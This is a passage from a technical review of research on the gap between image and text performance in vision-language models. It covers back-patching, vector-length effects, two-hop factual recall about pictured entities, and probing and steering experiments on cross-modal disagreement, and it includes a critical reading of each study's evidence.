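Back-patching gives the question tokens earlier access to visual tokens that resemble text more, but it also sends the visual tokens through some layers twice. To separate these effects, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the typed versions of the tasks. Typed content is text from the start, so any gain there must come from the extra computation. This gain was smaller than the gain for images in about 79% of cases. The main exception was factual recall, where typed prompts gained more in over half the cases for Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3.

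The researchers conclude that back-patching helps images mainly because it makes their content resemble text in earlier layers. But the comparison with text favours that conclusion, because text accuracy is often already too high to rise much. Qwen2-VL solves 99.2% of the typed sums, so back-patching can add at most 0.8 points there, while it could add up to 32.4 points on the drawn sums. All three models also score above 97% on typed sentiment questions. The 79% figure is how often images gained more than text, not how much more they gained.

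Nikankin and colleagues themselves suggest that visual inputs may need more processing than text, which could be enough to explain the larger gains. Pixtral's results fit this explanation, since it gained 4.0 points on colours, where it had done no better with text than with images.

Back-patching also works in text-only models. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for questions that take two steps, such as completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer as John Lennon, usually in its early layers, before it can retrieve Yoko Ono in later ones. Among questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own, at least one back-patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66%, depending on the model and the position.

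These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. But they show that a vector from a late layer can be useful in an early layer without any conversion from image to text. Biran and colleagues think that the knowledge needed for the second step may be stored in early layers, which the model has already passed by the time it finishes the first step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers a related explanation, that back-patching compensates for weak recall in the early layers. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a similar experiment with the text model Vicuna 13B, in which patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best.

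Training experiments also show that access to later results helps text models. *Back Attention* (2025) trained a one-layer model with a mechanism that lets a lower layer read features from higher up. This model learned faster than an ordinary one-layer model, as did a two-layer model.

Repeating back-patching on images doesn't settle the question, since one might expect further gains under either explanation. When Nikankin and colleagues applied their best settings up to ten times in a row, accuracy instead fell after the first application in all but one combination of model and task. They think the vectors become too unlike anything the layers handled in training. Comparing the results with those from random patches tests more directly whether the late content matters, and researchers have done this for factual recall.

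### Why visual tokens change slowly

Researchers have proposed several reasons why visual tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, and have retrained models to test one of them, a mismatch in vector length. The other evidence comes mostly from observing the vectors or from interventions that don't change the training.

Part of the delay may come from comparing visual tokens only with text from the same layer. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran almost three million image captions through each language model, saved the vectors of words in context from eight layers, and looked for those closest to each visual token. Visual tokens just entering the backbone were usually closest to text from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. With Qwen2-7B and the SigLIP encoder, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer.

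Image content may therefore resemble text from the start, but only text that the model has already processed for several layers. A score that compares image and text at the same layer would be low at first because the text tokens have not yet been processed that far, and it could rise later even if the visual tokens barely changed. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens change very little with depth, but they did not test whether the content they decoded affects the model's answers.

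Their follow-up work shows another weakness of nearest-neighbour measures. In three models, a few text vectors were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. After they corrected for this, about 50% to 80% of visual tokens had an interpretable match at every layer. Nikankin and colleagues' similarity score also uses the closest match, so such vectors could distort it.

Shanbhag and colleagues argue that visual tokens change little because the vision encoder has already done much of the processing. In PaliGemma-3B, they copied tokens' vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same. The divergence averaged 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They take this as proof that visual tokens undergo little or no transformation.

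A simpler explanation for the result is that the last layers no longer take much information from the visual tokens. Copying the early vectors into the middle layers changed the output more, with a divergence of 0.89, which would be expected if other positions take in the image information there. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text patch overwrote the last position, where the model produces its answer, and so was bound to have a huge effect.

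In another experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues replaced a few visual tokens at the input with the most similar words from a caption, and attention to those positions rose. They attribute the increase to the text tokens needing more processing. But the swap may have changed the length of the vectors as well as their content, and the researchers did not measure accuracy.

Vector length is the basis of a more precise explanation by Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*. In most current language models, each layer computes its update to the residual stream from a rescaled copy of the vector, so the update is about the same size whether the original is long or short. If it has length *C* and makes an angle φ with the vector *h*, it turns the vector by an angle θ, where

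$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\varphi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\varphi}.$$

An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only 1.4 degrees if it has length 40. In LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens entering the backbone have an average length of about 40, and text tokens about 1.1. The averages in Qwen2.5-VL are 57 and 0.9. In Kimi-VL, where they are 4.8 and 0.9, the two kinds of token change at more similar rates.

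To test the explanation, Li and colleagues trained models with the LLaVA-1.5 design, with and without an extra layer that shrinks visual tokens to the length of text tokens. The extra layer brought the rates of change closer together. With Llama 3.2 3B as the backbone, it also raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 59.0% to 62.0%.

This is good evidence that length affects how fast visual tokens change, but weaker evidence that slow change causes errors on images. The largest gain, 8 points, was on MMLU, used here as a text-only test. Visual tokens can't have affected those answers directly, so the extra layer must also have changed what the backbone learned in training. With Qwen2.5-7B, the simple version of the layer lowered scores on two of five image benchmarks. A version that corrected for weak training signals raised all five, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. None of these tests measured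 the gap on matched pairs.

Visual tokens don't always change more slowly than text tokens when their vectors are much longer. Li and colleagues found that the two change at almost the same rate in Ovis2.5-9B, which builds its visual tokens from a learned visual vocabulary whose vectors have an average length of 64, compared with 1.4 for text.

A model may be able to use visual tokens that don't resemble text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares models that place visual tokens in the input with models that inject image features layer by layer. Visual tokens in the input gradually merge with the text, while injected features stay separate from it at every depth. Cross-attention models such as Flamingo also answer questions using image vectors that never pass through the backbone. A model that receives visual tokens in its input could still need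 them to resemble text, because its later layers learned to work with tokens that do.

Researchers could test the timing hypothesis by training visual tokens to resemble text in earlier layers. Unlike back-patching, this would not send the tokens through any layer twice. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) designed a training objective that could be adapted for this test. It rewards a visual token that covers part of a cat for predicting the word "cat". If researchers applied the objective at different depths and the image-text gap narrowed most when the resemblance came early, that would support the timing hypothesis much more strongly than back-patching does.

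## Recalling facts about a pictured person or place

Late processing of image content should do the most harm when a model needs that content in its early layers. Venhoff and colleagues argue that factual recall has this need. Early layers look up facts about a named place, but some models recognise a photographed place only in their middle layers, after the lookup should have happened. Several adapted models recall far fewer facts from a photograph than from a name, and writing down the name first often helps. But the experiments don't establish whether recognition comes too late or is in a form that the early layers can't use.

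### Recognition before lookup

Suppose the prompt names the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in. Earlier research on text-only models found that early MLPs add facts about the glacier to the residual stream at the positions of its name. Attention heads in later layers then pass the requested fact to the last position, where the model writes "Argentina".

Given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, the model must recognize the glacier from the visual tokens before it can look up the country. If recognition finishes at layer 18, for example, the MLPs in layers 1 to 10 have already run, and the model can't return to them. It may then give the wrong country even though it can name the glacier. Venhoff and colleagues call this the two-hop problem.

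Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, had proposed a looser version, in which recognition takes up so many layers that too few remain for the lookup. When asked about the spouse, parent or child of a pictured person, models often named the person in the picture instead, an error that fits both versions.

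The two steps may not happen in such a strict order. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that in text-only models, the final answer to a multi-step question is often easier to decode at the last token than the intermediate answer, even in shallow layers. A VLM might likewise start to favour "Argentina" before it has fully identified the glacier.

### How much recall models lose

Venhoff and colleagues built a pool of 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia. Each VLM answers 1,000 questions about pictures it has identified correctly. The text-only model it was built from answers the same questions with the name in place of the picture. Native models weren't built from a text-only model, so both of their scores presumably come from the same model. Both prompts limit the response to one to five words, so shorter reasoning can't explain the gap.

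Eleven of the 14 models did worse from pictures, two did equally well and one did better. The table shows ten of them.

| Model | Type | From the name | From the picture | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | adapted | 41% | 23% | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | adapted | 44% | 28% | 16 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | adapted | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Pixtral-12B | adapted | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 5 |
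| GPT-4o | native | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | native | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapted | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | native | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | adapted | 49% | 53% | −4 |

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. Because both scores in a row come from the same questions, the standard error depends on *d*, the share of questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right:

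$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}, \qquad n = 1000.$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. If Gemma 3's answers from names and pictures were unrelated, *d* would be 48% and the 95% margin would be about 4.3 points either way. If *d* were 20%, the margin would be 2.8 points. Venhoff and colleagues report only the accuracies, rounded to whole points, so the exact margins are unknown.

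The seven models that lost five points or more clearly do worse from pictures. The four-point differences are probably real too, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, which favours pictures. Gemini's three-point difference would be significant if *d* were below about 23%, which is plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two-point difference would be significant only if *d* were below about 10%, so it could easily be chance. Gemma 3 12B showed no difference, but its true gap could be about three or four points in either direction.

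Comparing a VLM with its original text model also mixes two effects. Training on images may have made the VLM forget facts, which would look like a failure to recall them from pictures. It may also have taught the VLM new facts, which would hide such a failure. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's advantage could come from knowledge that the original Qwen2.5 lacks.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same VLM about an entity by name and by picture, using only entities that the model can name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45.3% with names to 27.6% with pictures. Forgetting can't explain this drop because the same model answered both versions. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B and by 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL, and all the overall drops were highly significant.

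Qwen2-VL's average loss was small, but its results varied widely between kinds of entity. It lost 12.5 points on celebrities but gained 16.8 on paintings, where the picture may allow a better guess. A picture can also help in other ways, such as when a French national team shirt suggests that the athlete speaks French.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found an even larger gap. They tested seven VLMs on foods, landmarks and everyday objects, and on sums with one handwritten digit. On average, the models got 84.7% right from names and 42.05% from pictures. But the researchers kept only questions that a model had already answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, which favours the named version. The gap was largest for the sums, where models got 98.66% right when the digit was named and 31.28% when it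 was pictured, though sums require no stored fact about a person or place. Models therefore seem to have trouble using what they recognise in any second step, so a theory about factual recall alone explains only part of the problem.

*Tanawpamana* (2026) reports a similar result for heritage sites in the Philippines. Models gave a site's area much more reliably from its name than from an image.

### When the entity becomes available

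To locate the lookup, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and added noise to the vectors for the name or picture. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs contributed to the answer. The text-only models relied on early layers at the name's positions and middle-to-late layers at the last position. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites for pictures too, but the three LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position.

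This supports the claim that the LLaVA models skip the early lookup. But the analysis used only correct answers, so these models sometimes recall a fact from a picture without relying much on the early MLPs. The early MLPs may still be the more reliable route.

The second test used linear probes to find out by which layer a model has recognised what a picture shows. Venhoff and colleagues trained the probes on 50 categories from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well from the first layers onward.

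However, the probes read the question tokens, not the visual tokens, so they show when information about the picture reaches the question. In the text version, the early lookup happens at the positions of the name, which the visual tokens replace when the entity is pictured. The entity could be readable in the visual tokens well before the question tokens receive it. Recognising one of 50 object categories may also take fewer layers than recognising a particular glacier.

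Cohen and colleagues asked three LLaVA models to identify a picture, but at one layer replaced the picture's visual tokens with those from a picture of something else. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the substituted entity every time if the swap came at or before layer 14. When the swap came around layer 20 of 32, the model began to name the original entity. By then, the original entity's identity had evidently reached other token positions, and the visual tokens mattered much less.

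A model may recognise an entity early even if the information transfers late. In another experiment, the researchers froze the visual tokens, giving them the same vectors at every layer up to layer 20. Even when the freeze began at the first layer, a version of LLaVA-MORE identified almost 50% of the entities it normally recognised. The vision encoder had already supplied enough information to identify these entities, although the backbone still had to turn it into a name.

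If late recognition causes the loss, it should be smaller for entities that a model can identify early. Cohen and colleagues compared those it identified with tokens frozen from before layer 5 with those that needed more processing:

| Version of LLaVA-MORE | Identified | From the name | From the picture | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 |
| CLIP encoder | late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 |
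| SigLIP encoder | early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 |
| SigLIP encoder | late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 |

The gap was slightly larger for entities identified early, which counts against a simple timing account. The evidence isn't strong, because accuracy from names was also higher for these entities and could therefore drop further. As a share of accuracy from names, the drop was slightly smaller for entities identified early, at 41% against 44% with one encoder and 44% against 50% with the other.

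Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present early but reach the question tokens too late. Another possibility is that the early MLPs can't use the identity in its visual form, because they learned to respond to the vectors of names. A visual token might contain enough information to identify the glacier but have a very different vector from "Perito Moreno". If so, training the model to make visual tokens more like the vectors of names would help, while extra layers might not.

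### Supplying the missing lookup

The third test by Venhoff and colleagues is an intervention. For each of the three LLaVA models, they chose 100 questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the VLM had answered wrongly. They then took these steps:

1. They ran the text-only model on the question with the name and saved its early MLP outputs at the name's positions.
2. They estimated, for every possible starting position in the VLM's prompt, how much inserting those outputs would favour the text model's answer.
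3. They inserted the outputs at the best position and checked whether the VLM now answered correctly.

The VLMs then answered 35% of the questions correctly. Inserting the same outputs at random positions worked for 16%, and back-patching the VLM's own visual tokens worked for 13%. These figures are shares of questions selected because the VLM had failed them, although Venhoff and colleagues describe them as shares of the performance gap recovered. Measuring the effect on the whole gap would also require counting the questions that the VLM answered correctly before patching but got wrong afterward.

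The random baseline is so high partly because a random patch still contains the text model's output for the right name, and quite possibly the fact itself. Later layers can sometimes use that information wherever it appears, so almost half of the 35% doesn't require careful placement.

The other 19 points don't measure the benefit of good placement alone either. The method chooses the position that most favours the text model's answer, which is always correct on these questions, so the search uses the correct answer and the random baseline doesn't. The researchers also report the best of several layer ranges. A fairer control would run the same search with MLP outputs for a different glacier.

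The random baseline is a poor comparison for back-patching because random patches bring in knowledge from another model, whereas back-patching only moves what the VLM has already computed. Correcting 13% that way could be a real achievement. But some wrong answers might become right after any disturbance, and the experiment has no control for this, such as copying visual tokens from an unrelated picture. The difference between 16% and 13% is within sampling error for 300 questions.

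The layers also differed. Back-patching used one fixed range per model, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B it copied layers 27–37 into layers 13–23, which may be too late to reach the early lookup. But even Nikankin and colleagues, who searched many ranges, gained little on factual recall.

The patching experiment shows that the later layers of a LLaVA model can use the result of the early lookup if someone inserts it. It is much weaker evidence that the lookup was missing because recognition came late. The inserted outputs replace the lookup's result, so they would help just as much if the VLM had recognised the glacier early but in an unusable form.

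### Writing down the name first

A model can also use its early layers to recall a fact if it first writes the name of the pictured person or place. Once its response contains "Perito Moreno Glacier", those words enter the first layer as ordinary text tokens. The early MLPs can then look up the country as if the user had typed the name.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is told to reason before answering. For pictures, they told the model to describe the image, identify the entity, summarise its knowledge of the entity and then answer. For names, they asked only for background knowledge and an answer.

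| Model | Gain from the name | Gain from the picture | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 | −1 | 11 → 17 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 5 | 5 | 18 → 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1 | 9 | 16 → 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 4 | 15 | 12 → 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 6 | 4 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 6 | 0 → −5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5 | 15 | 2 → −8 |

Reasoning helped more with pictures than with names in 11 of the 14 models. The text-only models gained too, so only the extra gain with pictures can come from naming the entity or describing the picture.

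However, the pattern across models doesn't fit the timing account well. If late recognition were the cause, naming should help the LLaVA models most and Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B least, because the probes found early recognition in those two. But with pictures, naming raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 15 points and LLaVA-MORE's by only 5. Weak reasoning may explain some of the LLaVA results, since the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 often gave badly structured responses, but it can't explain Qwen2.5-VL-7B's large gain.

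A cleaner test would have the model write only the name before answering, with no further reasoning. Shi's experiments on lookups in rendered text came close to this, and most of the benefit of reasoning there came from turning the image into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found a related effect in tasks that require matching parts of images. Models did much better with things they could name than with unfamiliar ones, even when their representations contained the necessary detail. But some models can learn to do well without names, so words are useful but perhaps not essential.

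### Training, and Gemma 3's missing gap

Venhoff and colleagues suggest that extensive training on images teaches a model to recognise entities early enough for the usual lookup. Qwen2.5-VL is an adapted model, but it shows little or no loss after further training on more than four trillion tokens. Gemma 3, which trained on images from early on, shows none. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and lost 12 points.

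This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in their encoders, data and backbones as well as in the amount of training. Native training doesn't reliably remove the gap, as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each lost four points. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could train one backbone on increasing amounts of image data and measure the gap along the way.

Gemma 3 12B's zero gap also seems to conflict with the large gaps that Nikankin and colleagues found in counting and in naming colours by position. Those tasks require the model to find and separate several objects, and stored facts can't make up for a mistake. Venhoff and colleagues discard pictures whose subject the model can't name, which removes many failures of perception before they measure the gap. A model might therefore be good at recalling facts about an entity it recognises in a picture and still be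 poor at extracting other information from the picture.

That doesn't explain the 14-point gap between text and images that Nikankin and colleagues also found in factual recall. But the people and places they named in text didn't fully match the ones they showed in photographs. If the photographs included people and places that Gemma 3 couldn't recognise, that alone could account for the gap.

A net gap of zero can also hide many individual failures. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and three other VLMs on popular entities, plants and animals. On 13% to 21% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, the model recognised the entity but answered correctly only when the question included the name. The researchers didn't subtract questions with the opposite result, so these figures aren't comparable with a difference in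 accuracy. Their recognition test was also lenient, because it asked the model to say yes or no to a supplied name, with three wrong names as a check. On rendered text, van Sprang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B gave the same answer in all three forms of a question only 75.5% of the time.

When a prompt contradicts what Gemma 3 has memorized, the model also answers from memory far more often if the entity is pictured than if it is named. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", followed by a question about the tower. They used only facts that the model could recall from both the name and the picture. When asked for a building's country, Gemma 3 12B answered from memory 2.2% of the time if the question named the building, and 83.0% if it showed a picture.

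To find the cause, the researchers ablated MLPs at the entity's positions, five layers at a time. When the entity was shown in a picture, ablating early MLPs in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B moved the models towards the false statement. So these MLPs retrieve facts about pictured entities, as the attribution results suggested. When the entity was named in text, the ablation had much less effect. When the researchers stopped the name's positions from attending to the false statement, the models moved back towards memory, mostly because the MLPs became active again.

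Paraselli and colleagues conclude that when given a name, the model detects the conflict early and suppresses the lookup, but when given a picture, it takes too long to match it with "Eiffel Tower" in the statement. Back-patching visual tokens from later layers into the first layer brought the answers for pictures close to those for names. Gemma 3 may therefore recognize a picture early enough to recall facts about it but too late to make this comparison.

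Writing also has limits as a remedy. Even with chain-of-thought prompts, the three models tested answered from memory more often when given a picture than when given a name, by 16 to 31 points. If the lack of a written name were the only problem, reasoning should have removed most of this difference. The size of the effect also varies by model, since Gemma 3 27B answered from memory about 3% of the time in both versions of the building question.

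### Misrecognition in newer models

These studies discard misrecognised pictures, which may now be the main source of error. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, examined four recent models that reason at length, including Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5-9B. On average, 76.3% of the models' wrong answers followed from mistaking the pictured entity for another. Replacing the picture with the right name corrected 84.9% of these cases, so the models usually knew the fact.

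Long reasoning gives these models many chances to name what is pictured, but a wrong name leads to the wrong fact. Min and colleagues therefore inserted a distinctive visual clue into the reasoning just before the model proposed a wrong entity. For a painting of two bearded men, the clue might be the keys that identify Saint Peter. This raised recognition by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 for a general description. The researchers had kept only clues that let another model identify the entity without the picture, so the clues themselves partly identified the entity. They used questions that the model answered correctly in some attempts, so it had the necessary knowledge but didn't always retrieve it.

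*GraphSeer* (2026) reports similar results for Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 difficult queries. The model could name the entity in only 35% and 47% of the photographs, respectively. It answered 6% and 11% of the queries from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question included the name. Poor recognition is enough to explain this small advantage for names, without a delay in the layers.

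## Internal differences that predict disagreement and those that cause it

A simpler explanation for the image-text gap is that a model's internal vectors for images lie far from its vectors for text. The main evidence comes from van Sprang and colleagues, who found that models that match pictures to words more accurately also answer more consistently. But this is a correlation across models, so it can't show what causes the disagreement. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) intervened inside models, using audio and image versions of the same questions. Changing the internal differences that predicted disagreement had almost no effect on the answers. Shifting the vectors along a separate set of directions did create disagreement, but reliably only when the shifts were very large.

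### The gap in contrastive models

The idea comes from models such as CLIP, which have one encoder for images and another for captions. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that images and captions still occupy separate regions, and that they do so even when the encoders have random weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two encoders start with two separate cones, and contrastive training preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that started without separate cones and still ended with a gap, which suggests that contrastive training can also create one.

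A large distance need not do any harm. Suppose CLIP scores each caption *t* against an image *x* by their dot product, and that every caption vector moves by the same amount *c*:

$$x\cdot(t_j + c) = x\cdot t_j + x\cdot c.$$

Every caption's score changes by the same amount, so the best caption for the image is still the best, however large *c* is. Real models also rescale their vectors to a fixed length, so a shift can change the ranking, for better or worse. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's results on several tasks by widening the gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) compares four ways of removing the gap, and shifting one set of vectors towards the other hurt retrieval most. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports gains from narrowing the gap in medical models, but the best separation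 depended on the task.

These results don't apply directly to VLMs, because the language backbone processes the vectors further and can learn to use them wherever they lie.

### Similarity and consistency across models

To test the explanation in VLMs, van Sprang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, each with a label such as "cat". They gave the models the photograph, an image of the written label, and the label as text. At each layer, they averaged the image token vectors and the text token vectors separately, then checked whether each image had a higher cosine similarity to its own label than to any of the other 999. A model's similarity score was its highest share of correct matches at any layer.

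Computing the score required access to activations, so van Sprang and colleagues could use only the 11 open models in their study. Models with higher scores tended to answer a larger share of REST questions identically in every form. The researchers suggest that models reason inconsistently when their text and image representations occupy distinct regions.

But the score measures whether each image is more similar to its own label than to the others, not how close the images and text are overall. An image with a similarity of 0.2 to its own label and at most 0.1 to the others is matched correctly, even though all the text is far away. The match can also be wrong when the text is close, for example if the similarity is 0.90 to the right label and 0.91 to another. The correlation therefore concerns how well a model pairs images with the right words, and is little evidence of whether image and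 text vectors lie in distinct regions.

General ability could also explain the correlation. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMMU, a broad test of questions about pictures, tend to be more consistent. A stronger model may recognise more photographs and solve more questions in every form, without either causing the other. With only 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and the effect of similarity can't be separated from the effects of size, training data and ability.

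A single score per model also can't explain why a model's consistency changes with the task. Van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, shown as a photograph, a diagram or text. InternVL3-14B gave the same answer in all three forms 58.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% on REST. Gemma 3 4B was more consistent on the chess questions (59.0%) than on REST (53.9%).

Van Sprang and colleagues propose a causal test: train a model's image and text representations to be more similar and see whether its answers become more consistent. The training experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues don't isolate the effect of this similarity, because the researchers also trained the models to produce the right responses, which could have changed much else.

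### Finding the answer and the signs of disagreement

Cho and Park looked for differences between individual questions instead of between models. They tested three omni models, which accept audio as well as images and text: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4 E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5. The questions came from two parts of the XModBench benchmark, 465 from "spatial" and 1,350 from "external". Each question had two versions, one with a sound as evidence and one with an image, and both had the same four options, A to D. The two versions got different answers on 23% to 70% of questions, depending on the model and the part of the benchmark.

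To find where a model represents its answer, they took the vector *h* at the last position of the prompt and trained a linear probe to predict the letter that the model would choose, right or wrong. The probe has a weight vector for each letter. Only differences between the four scores affect its prediction, so the weights provide at most three independent directions. Cho and Park call the space along these directions the Answer Subspace. If the columns of *Q* are three perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, the vector splits into two parts:

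$$h = \underbrace{QQ^\top h}_{\text{answer part}} + \underbrace{(I-QQ^\top)\,h}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

In the last layer, the answer part matched the letter the model chose at least 93.7% of the time. It still matched the model's new choice when the researchers moved the options to different letters.

They then trained a second probe on the remainders from the audio and image versions, and on the difference between them, to predict whether the two letters would differ. Two directions contained nearly all the information this probe could use. With these two directions, the probe was 64% to 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on the answer part alone was 50% to 65% accurate.

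Cho and Park's conclusion that information about disagreement lies mainly outside the answer part holds only for linear probes. Both letters can be read almost perfectly from the answer part, which is enough to tell whether they differ, but a linear probe can't compare them. If the two possible answers are coded as +1 and −1, the versions agree at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and disagree at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and no straight line separates the two groups.

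The second probe must therefore rely on something else that accompanies disagreement. Cho and Park suggest it may partly be the difficulty or ambiguity of the question. Consistent with this, when they applied a moderate shift to the answer part in Qwen2.5-Omni, the prediction changed on 55% of the "external" questions where the versions had disagreed and 16% of those where they had agreed, as one would expect if the model's choice between answers had been closer on the questions with disagreement. But that comparison covers only 100 questions, and only four of the six combinations of model and question type showed a difference in this direction.

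The average distance between audio and image vectors doesn't explain the signal. The direction that separates the two kinds of input is almost perpendicular to the two disagreement directions. A fixed offset couldn't identify which questions lead to disagreement, because it is the same for every question. At most, it could change an answer when the choice was already close.

### Shifting one version or both

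A signal can predict disagreement without causing it, as in a made-up model with only two numbers in each vector. The model answers A if the first number is positive and B if it is negative. The second number is higher for harder questions but doesn't affect the answer.

| Change | Audio version | Image version | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | A and A |
| Subtract 5 from the first number, image only | (2, 1) | (−4, 1) | A and B |
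| Subtract 5 from the first number, both versions | (−3, 1) | (−4, 1) | B and B |
| Add 5 to the second number, image only | (2, 1) | (1, 6) | A and A |

On a hard question, the vectors might be (0.3, 6) and (−0.2, 6), so the answers differ. Across many questions, a high second number would predict disagreement, though changing it would never change an answer.

Cho and Park made the same kinds of change in the real models, about three quarters of the way up the backbone. They measured each shift in standard deviations of the vectors' coordinates in the relevant subspace. At 40 standard deviations, shifting the answer part changed 83% to 100% of predictions. Shifting the vectors along the disagreement directions changed at most 5%, and along random directions at most 9%.

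For each combination, they then took 60 questions on which the audio and image versions had agreed and shifted the answer part in one or both versions. The table shows how often the answers then differed, as a range over the six combinations.

| Shift, in standard deviations | One version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–5% | 3–20% |
| 5 | 0–22% | 8–33% |
| 10 | 2–87% | 18–55% |
| 20 | 37–100% | 7–60% |
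| 40 | 77–100% | 5–25% |

With the largest shift, changing one version creates disagreement, and changing both mostly preserves agreement. The method nearly guarantees this result because the researchers always push the vector towards the next letter. If the shift is large enough, two versions that both start at A should both end at B.

Shifting both versions causes more disagreement than shifting one when the shifts are 5 standard deviations or less. A small shift often changes only one of the two answers, and shifting both versions gives each answer a chance to change. These small shifts are the most realistic, because when the versions disagree without any intervention, their answer parts typically lie only 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations apart. The largest shift is roughly 14 to 19 times that distance.

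The shifts used to compare the answer and disagreement directions also differ in length. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the "external" questions, one standard deviation is 7.24 units in the answer part and only 0.84 along the disagreement directions, so a shift of 40 standard deviations is about 290 units long for the answer part and 34 for the disagreement directions. Shifts of that size changed 98% and 1.5% of predictions, respectively. An answer shift of 5 standard deviations makes a fairer comparison with the 34-unit disagreement shift because it is about 36 units long, and it changed 9% of predictions. The answer directions still matter more, but the gap is much smaller than when both shifts are 40 standard deviations.

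Later layers may also partly undo a shift. In a check on 40 questions, the shift along the disagreement directions shrank from 40 standard deviations to about 4 in deeper layers, and to less than 1 after the final rescaling. The null result therefore shows that these directions have little influence from that layer onward, but they could have mattered in earlier layers.

The models also don't seem to depend much on the answer part at that layer. When Cho and Park removed it instead of shifting it, at most 9 of 240 predictions changed in any combination. So shifting the answer part is enough to change an answer, but the model can usually reach the same answer without it. Presumably, later layers can recover the answer from the rest of the vector or from other positions.

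The experiment shows that two versions give different answers if a researcher pushes their answer parts far enough apart. It doesn't explain how a sound and an image of the same thing lead to different answer parts. The model could misrecognise the picture or process image content late, or the evidence could differ, since a recording and an image rarely carry exactly the same information. Typed and rendered text contain the same words, so their disagreements may have different causes.

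### Interventions on images and text

None of the text-image studies discussed here compares shifts in one version with the same shifts in both. Juan and colleagues came closest by exchanging answer directions between typed and drawn sums, but they left out sums for which the answers to the two versions differed.

Other interventions suggest that image and text vectors can lie far apart and still work in similar ways. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tested models that produce both text and images. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Adding a vector for formal language made the people and rooms in generated images look more formal, and adding one for low image resolution made the model's text shorter and less certain, even though text and image vectors occupied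 clearly separate regions. If image vectors differ from text vectors by a constant offset *c*, the direction from one concept to another is the same in both, because (*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*.

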